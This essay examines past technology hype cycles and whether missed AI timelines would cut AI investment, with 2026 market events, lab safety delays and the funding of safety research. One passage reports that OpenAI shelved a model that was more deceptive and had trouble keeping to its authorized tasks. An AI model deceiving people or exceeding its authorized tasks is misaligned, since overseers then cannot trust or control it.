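A stationary fuel cell makes electricity and heat for a building from hydrogen or natural gas without burning the fuel. Around 2000, several companies planned to sell them to homeowners within a year or two, but the home units didn't arrive on time. Shares in one of the companies, Plug Power, rose from $15 at its initial public offering in late 1999 to about $150 in early 2000, then fell below $10 by 2002.

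Expectations for stationary fuel cells peaked in 2001 and then dropped sharply, but companies and researchers largely kept developing them. They had become less optimistic about how soon the technology would succeed without giving up their broader reasons for wanting it. They had also begun to build shared institutions around it, which made it easier for each organization to continue.

*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) compared different kinds of organization and found that companies did not all react in the same way. In Japan, manufacturers launched a home fuel cell in 2009 and, with the help of subsidies, had sold more than 300,000 by about 2020. That was a real market, though far below the government's target of 1.4 million.

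Hydrogen cars had a harder time. Daimler and other carmakers had talked of selling them from 2004, then postponed their plans. Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after ten years of hype, hydrogen researchers struggled to raise money, especially from private investors, and felt they were suffering for their earlier promises. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) suggests why the two outcomes differed. Disappointment did most harm where people hadn't used the period of optimism to turn their high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments.

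Hydrogen cars also needed new filling stations, while a home fuel cell could use the existing gas supply. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of hybrid and fuel-cell cars, found that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. Nobody will build filling stations without expecting cars to use them, so a carmaker that forecasts cautiously may never get the stations it needs. Exaggeration can therefore help at first, even if it makes later funding harder to find.

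### The fiber-optic build-out

The fiber companies delivered the technology they had promised, but they were wrong about demand. In the late 1990s, executives and government officials repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, but the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that by then it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by almost 2,000 and the estimated rate by eight.

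Companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the faster rate. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colors of light down one strand, which let each cable carry far more data and added to the surplus capacity. In 2001 analysts estimated that customers were using only about 3% of American long-distance capacity.

Prices collapsed, and American telecom companies cut their capital expenditure by more than half between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after revealing a huge accounting fraud. Shareholders in both companies lost everything, and lenders lost much of their money. Shares in Corning, which supplied the glass fiber, fell from more than $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002.

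The cables still worked, however, and a Singapore company that bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million could make a profit at prices that would have ruined the original owners. Traffic kept growing throughout the crash, and over the following decade video streaming and cloud computing used much of the spare capacity. The builders' debts came due several years too early for them to benefit.

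Fiber is the clearest case of an investment that was good for the public and terrible for the people who paid for it. This was possible only because cable lasts for decades, whereas a Lisp machine left unused for ten years would have been worth almost nothing.

### The disappointments nobody studies

| Case | What people expected | What arrived | Effect on funding | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
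| British AI | A chess champion by 1968, then general robots | Programs that solved small problems | Most universities lost support | Ten years, after Japan's announcement |
| American AI, late 1980s | Self-driving military vehicles and general expert systems by about 1993 | Slow test vehicles and some useful planning systems | DARPA cut AI and robotics by at least 34%; many start-ups' investors lost out | Not until the 2010s |
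| Self-driving cars | Large robotaxi services by about 2020 | 400,000 Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion; GM stopped after spending over $10 billion | About four to six years, for Waymo only |
| Stationary fuel cells | Home units by about 2001 | A subsidized Japanese market from 2009 | Shareholders lost heavily, but development mostly continued | Little interruption to the work |
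| Fiber | Traffic doubling every 100 days | Traffic doubling every year | Capital expenditure fell by more than half; shareholders and lenders lost out | About a decade for demand, never for the first shareholders |

These cases don't show how often a missed promise leads to a funding crash, because four of the five are famous for their crashes. Suppose 100 technologies miss their deadlines and ten lose their funding. If historians write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the technologies they study will have lost their funding, although the true rate is 10%.

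The research firm Gartner introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995. In this model, a peak of inflated expectations leads to a sharp decline, so people who use it tend to look for peaks and crashes. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) asks whether historians have forgotten a wave of AI, an attempt around 2000 to make the web readable by programs that would run errands for their users. It fell well short of its ambitions, but nobody remembers an AI winter afterward.

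Some projects keep their funding despite long delays. The governments behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, originally planned to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and asked for another €5 billion. The governments have kept paying, probably because a treaty binds them, they have already built much of the machine and they don't expect it to earn a profit.

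To estimate the risk, researchers would need to collect dated promises before their outcomes were known, then follow the funding of every technology that missed its date. They would also need to record interest rates, public budgets and competing technologies, since the DARPA figures show how easily a general cut can be mistaken for a loss of confidence in AI.

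## Whether missed timelines would cut AI investment now

Past funding collapses don't show how likely another is, so people arguing about today's AI boom look mostly at current spending, sales and test scores. Some call the boom a bubble, and others point out that AI has improved faster than almost anyone forecast. Both groups can be right, because a technology can develop faster than forecast and still take too long to earn its investors a return.

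### Three views of the boom

Gary Gensler, who led the US Securities and Exchange Commission until January 2025, told CNN in November 2026 that AI was "already a bubble." He reasoned that markets "fund the infrastructure in anticipation of revenues, but the revenues come later" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). Gensler compares AI to electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, when investment grew, levelled off and then shrank. He expects a downturn to begin before the November 2028 presidential election.

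A Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网's *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026), adds that Gensler thinks lenders have lent too much, too quickly. He says off-balance-sheet deals and AI companies' financing of one another hide how much the lenders could lose. He expects a recession like the one after the dot-com crash, but milder than in 2008. Ed Yardeni, who runs a market research firm, replies in the same report that the recent fall in AI shares may be only a correction, because chip makers' shares are cheaper relative to their earnings than the market as a whole, unlike in 1999. But those earnings come from the spending that Gensler expects to fall, so the shares are cheap only if the spending lasts.

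Gensler's case is about debt and timing, so he could be right even if the technology is excellent. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked at the technology itself in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
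| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model finishes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems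 in September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is less critical of one group's forecasts for 2025. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Its forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong for that year, though the large errors were still underestimates.

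Todd's figures also show that use of AI lags far behind its ability. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks, though that was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. As he had expected, Todd has not yet seen a large effect on GDP or employment. His prediction of $225 billion in annualized revenue for frontier AI by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were making little more than half of that in the autumn.

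The economists Bernstein and Cummings also see AI's potential. They expect trillions of dollars in profit, but too late to justify today's spending. They doubt that the labs will be the ones to profit, because the labs own little of the infrastructure they depend on and business customers have started to cut back.

All three views can be true at once. Suppose a company borrows 100 to build a data center whose chips last five years, and it will earn 40 a year after running costs once customers start using AI heavily. If they start immediately, the company earns 200 over the life of the chips. If they start three years late, it earns only 80 and can't repay the loan. The models may have been excellent from the first day, as Todd would stress, and whoever buys new chips in year six may also make large profits, as Bernstein and Cummings expect. The original lender still loses money, which is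 Gensler's point.

These writers therefore disagree mainly about how soon customers will pay. Sales that beat the forecasts can still be too low for the companies building data centers, which need several times today's revenue by 2030.

### GPT-5 and the money that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many users thought it was a smaller improvement than its name suggested, and some were angry that OpenAI had removed the older GPT-4o, which it restored for paying customers within days. On launch day, GPT-5 also seemed worse than it was because of a fault in the software that chooses which version of the model answers each question.

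GPT-5 fell short of its publicity more than of the trend in AI progress. By METR's measure, it could complete tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, compared with roughly an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to adopt their view for that reason alone. They think AI's effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organizations adapt to it, so the strength or weakness of a new model would not prove or refute their view.

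Investors kept buying shares in AI labs at higher valuations. In early September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, almost three times its value in March. In October, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the spring.

AI shares did fall for a few days that August, after Altman said investors were overexcited and researchers at MIT reported that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had produced no measurable return. Those worries were more about revenue than GPT-5's ability. OpenAI's sales were still growing quickly, and the US Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September. The episode shows that funding can continue after a disappointing launch when sales are rising and interest rates are falling, but it doesn't show what would happen without those conditions.

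### Forecasters who moved their dates

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving "around 2030" as the likely date of AGI. He said that his group's expected dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and had since moved a little later.

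The spending figures show no sign that investors minded. Quarterly capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta grew by more than 80% over the following year. The companies had committed much of that money before Kokotajlo's remark, but they also raised their spending plans during 2026.

AI progress has since stayed close to the scenario. Todd cites a 2026 estimate by Kokotajlo's group that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the world would be about two to five months behind the scenario after 18 months. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. An investor who cared mostly about sales had little reason to worry about AGI arriving in 2030 instead of 2027.

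This evidence concerns a small change in an uncertain forecast. If the same people announced that AGI was 20 years away, investors might well react, because they could no longer expect it to arrive during the life of today's data centers.

### The sell-off around Anthropic's listing

Investors had stronger reasons to worry in the autumn of 2026. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day. Landymore reports that search advertising had grown more slowly than expected, partly because Google was struggling to make money from AI answers that keep users away from ordinary search ads. Google's AI worked well enough to change how people searched, which hurt the company's main source of revenue.

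Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and rose 17% above their $83 offer price, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.0%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about interest rates. Minutes published the day before showed that almost all Federal Reserve officials expected to raise rates again in December. All eleven sectors of the index fell, consumer and health care companies the most, so the cause probably wasn't specific to AI. Dittman (2026), in *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*, also says that technology was not the main drag on the market.

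Some investors had become more doubtful about AI, though. The fund manager Jed Ellerbroek told Reuters that over the previous month or two he had lowered his expectations for data center spending. In The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026), he predicted that data centers would cost more and take longer to build, and pointed to the midterm elections and a crisis at Nvidia. He didn't suggest that the models had stopped improving.

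The next day Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 12% and closed 8.5% lower (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Landymore attributes the fall to early investors cashing in. The market then recovered quickly. The S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025 after Nvidia's board brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was facing questions about how advanced chips had reached China (Heffernan, 2026, *The Week Ahead, 30 November 2026*).

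December 4 gives the clearest evidence, because interest rates can't easily explain why AI shares fell that day. A weak jobs report reduced fears of further rate rises, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.07% to 5.01%, which would normally help technology shares. But Nvidia and the chip company Broadcom each fell about 8%, even though more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors had just learned that OpenAI's revenue was behind its targets. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) adds a second cause, a report that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing.

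Capability mattered that day only because it affected sales. People familiar with OpenAI's finances partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 for the shortfall, and *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. OpenAI had reduced both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it wanted. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares hardly moved and were trading 45% above their offer price. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. So investors had become more doubtful about OpenAI and its suppliers, but they hadn't abandoned frontier labs in general.

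Interest rates are also partly a result of the boom. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that the AI build-out was adding to inflation, and central banks raise rates to fight inflation. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits the most. If investors want a return of 16% a year instead of 15%, a payoff due in five years loses about 4% of its present value, and one due in ten years loses about 8%. A company that expects most of its profit after AGI therefore loses more of its value than one that already profits from today's models.

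### When a lab delays on purpose

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

Withholding GPT-6.1 may have cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. In October and November, when the model would have been new, OpenAI's revenue stalled at about $50 billion a year, about $12 billion below its target. GPT-6.2's reception and competition from Anthropic and Google may explain the whole gap, and releasing a deceptive model could also have driven customers away. But if GPT-6.1 would have sold well, withholding it caused part of the shortfall that upset investors in December.

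OpenAI was private when it shelved the model. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told Fortune that a stock market listing now would be "ill-advised," which put it off until at least 2027. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman had also agreed that the industry should slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's losses also gave it financial reasons to delay a listing.

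Amodei had called for slower development that weekend, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. AI shares fell worldwide on the Monday. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, didn't think investors would necessarily object to the calls, because the labs weren't offering to stop training models or to stop increasing their use of computing. In the 11 months to August, Anthropic agreed to buy $517 billion of computing, enough to draw 14.8 gigawatts of power. If Luria is right, the market's reaction that Monday is weak evidence of how it would treat a lab that really stopped.

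In November Amodei made a more specific proposal in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other rules, he wants the law to make frontier labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A lab could still sell the stronger model during the wait, so it would lose little revenue until the next model was late. If investors want a 15% annual return, a 90-day delay cuts the present value of a payoff by about 3%. Four such delays before the payoff would cut it by about 13%, on top of whatever the lab spent during the waits.

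Competition is a bigger threat to such a delay than discounting. On December 3 the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the closed labs, so a 90-day wait that Chinese developers ignored could use up almost the whole lead in the public figures. The closed labs' true lead is probably longer. A law, unlike a voluntary pause, would at least bind a lab's American rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that rules written to suit the leading companies would protect them from competition.

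Shareholders can make a safety delay harder even if they have few votes. A listed lab reports its sales every quarter, and employees can see their own shares lose value each day that a model is late. They may then press for a release or leave for a rival. But a listing also gives a lab money that shareholders can't demand back. Anthropic's $81 billion would fund many months of delay, though the company would have to pay its computing contracts first.

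The labs' legal structures offer some protection. Investors who dislike a delay at Anthropic can sell their shares but can't easily replace the board, and OpenAI's foundation can halt a release on safety grounds. However, these structures don't oblige investors to keep funding either lab.

The chip shortage also limits how much money a lab would lose from a delay, at least for now. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so during a pause it could move chips from training to serving paying customers. If the shortage ended, a pause would leave the lab paying for idle chips.

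### Who would lose money

The effects of a funding cut would depend on how soon each company needed cash. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three more years at that rate. But 박 reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. If its funding were cut, OpenAI would need to renegotiate its contracts long before it had cut all the ordinary running costs it could. Gensler has a similar worry about Anthropic, and told Bloomberg that "they don't have the cash flows yet" (*Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close*, in his newsletter Power and Consequences, 2026).

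Google DeepMind would be safer because advertising funds it, though Alphabet's bad day in October shows that AI can weaken advertising revenue too.

If the labs cut their spending, most of that money would come out of other companies' sales. 凤凰网 quotes Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, as warning that demand for trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure increasingly comes from just OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's $750 billion of computing commitments and the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic had disclosed by mid-November add up to more than $1.6 trillion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could survive losing much of that because they have other profitable businesses. Gensler expects collapses and bankruptcies among smaller cloud firms that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them to AI developers. Shares in CoreWeave, one such firm, fell 12% on December 4. Oracle's shares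 fell to their lowest in more than three years.

If those firms failed, their lenders would also lose money. Rowley (2026) reports in *Where will investors go if or when the AI bubble pops?* that Mohamed El-Erian, former chief executive of the bond investor Pimco, believes borrowing finances much of the boom. A fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, but unpaid loans can force banks and funds to lend less to everyone, which is how a problem in AI could lead to the recession that Gensler predicts.

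A missed timeline could sharply reduce sales at chip makers such as Nvidia even if nobody used less AI or lost access to it, because chip sales depend on how fast computing capacity grows. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing and a fifth of it wears out each year. To grow by 50%, buyers need 50 new units plus 20 replacements, or 70 in all. If they decide to grow by only 20%, they need 40. Chip orders fall by 43%, although total computing capacity is still rising.

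### Safety teams and universities

Safety researchers would be vulnerable in a different way, because much of their work won't make money soon. In early 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed its seven-person ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Twitter had dismissed most of its ethical machine learning team a few months earlier, after Musk bought the company. Frontier labs depend on safety work more than those companies did, since customers and regulators expect tests before a release. A lab short of money would probably keep the staff who run those tests and cut research on problems that future models might cause.

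If AI shares collapsed, independent safety groups could lose donations in the same year that labs were cutting their own research. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and Anthropic matches its employees' donations, which often depend on the value of their shares. But less money for training would slow the arrival of dangerous models, so the remaining researchers might have more time per problem. Whether that would make up for the lost research funding depends on how much labs cut from training and from research.

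Universities rely more on government grants than on investors, so a crash would affect them later and less directly. They might benefit, since out-of-work engineers would be easier to hire and unused data centers cheaper to rent. But a recession could also shrink public budgets, and AI companies support some academic work with cash or free computing. Nvidia, for example, contributed to the $152 million package for Ai2. Universities would also have fewer new open models to study if the companies that make them ran short of money.

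### What open weights would preserve

If an open-weight developer failed, others could keep running its existing models and selling access to them. But nobody would fix the models' faults or update their knowledge unless someone else paid to train them further.

Something like this nearly happened to Stability AI. In early 2024 it was short of money, its chief executive resigned and several of the researchers who had built its image generator, Stable Diffusion, left. People kept using and adapting Stable Diffusion, because its weights had been released, but building the next model took experienced people and new money. New investors rescued the company that June. Some of the departed researchers founded Black Forest Labs, which raised $31 million and in August released a stronger family of image models, some with open weights. Large language models would be harder to replace in this way,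 because they cost far more to train.

A closed model could also stay in use if its maker failed. Its weights are valuable, so administrators would probably sell them to a richer company. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. After a sale, customers would depend on the new owner's prices, rules and willingness to keep the model running, unlike users of an open-weight model.

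Companies with other sources of profit are the most likely to pay for new open models after a crash. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, and can afford more whether or not investors favor AI. Meta can pay from its advertising revenue, but it has closed its models before when that suited its business. Nvidia has the clearest interest in giving models away because they help it sell chips, but a crash would reduce its sales just when others needed its help. DeepSeek and Moonshot spend much less than the American labs and might survive on less money, but they would have fewer new American models and ideas to learn from.

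Governments could pay too. A Swiss public consortium has already released a national model, and a government doesn't need to profit from one. But to keep up with the frontier, a government would have to spend many times what Ai2 has received, during a recession when it was collecting less tax.
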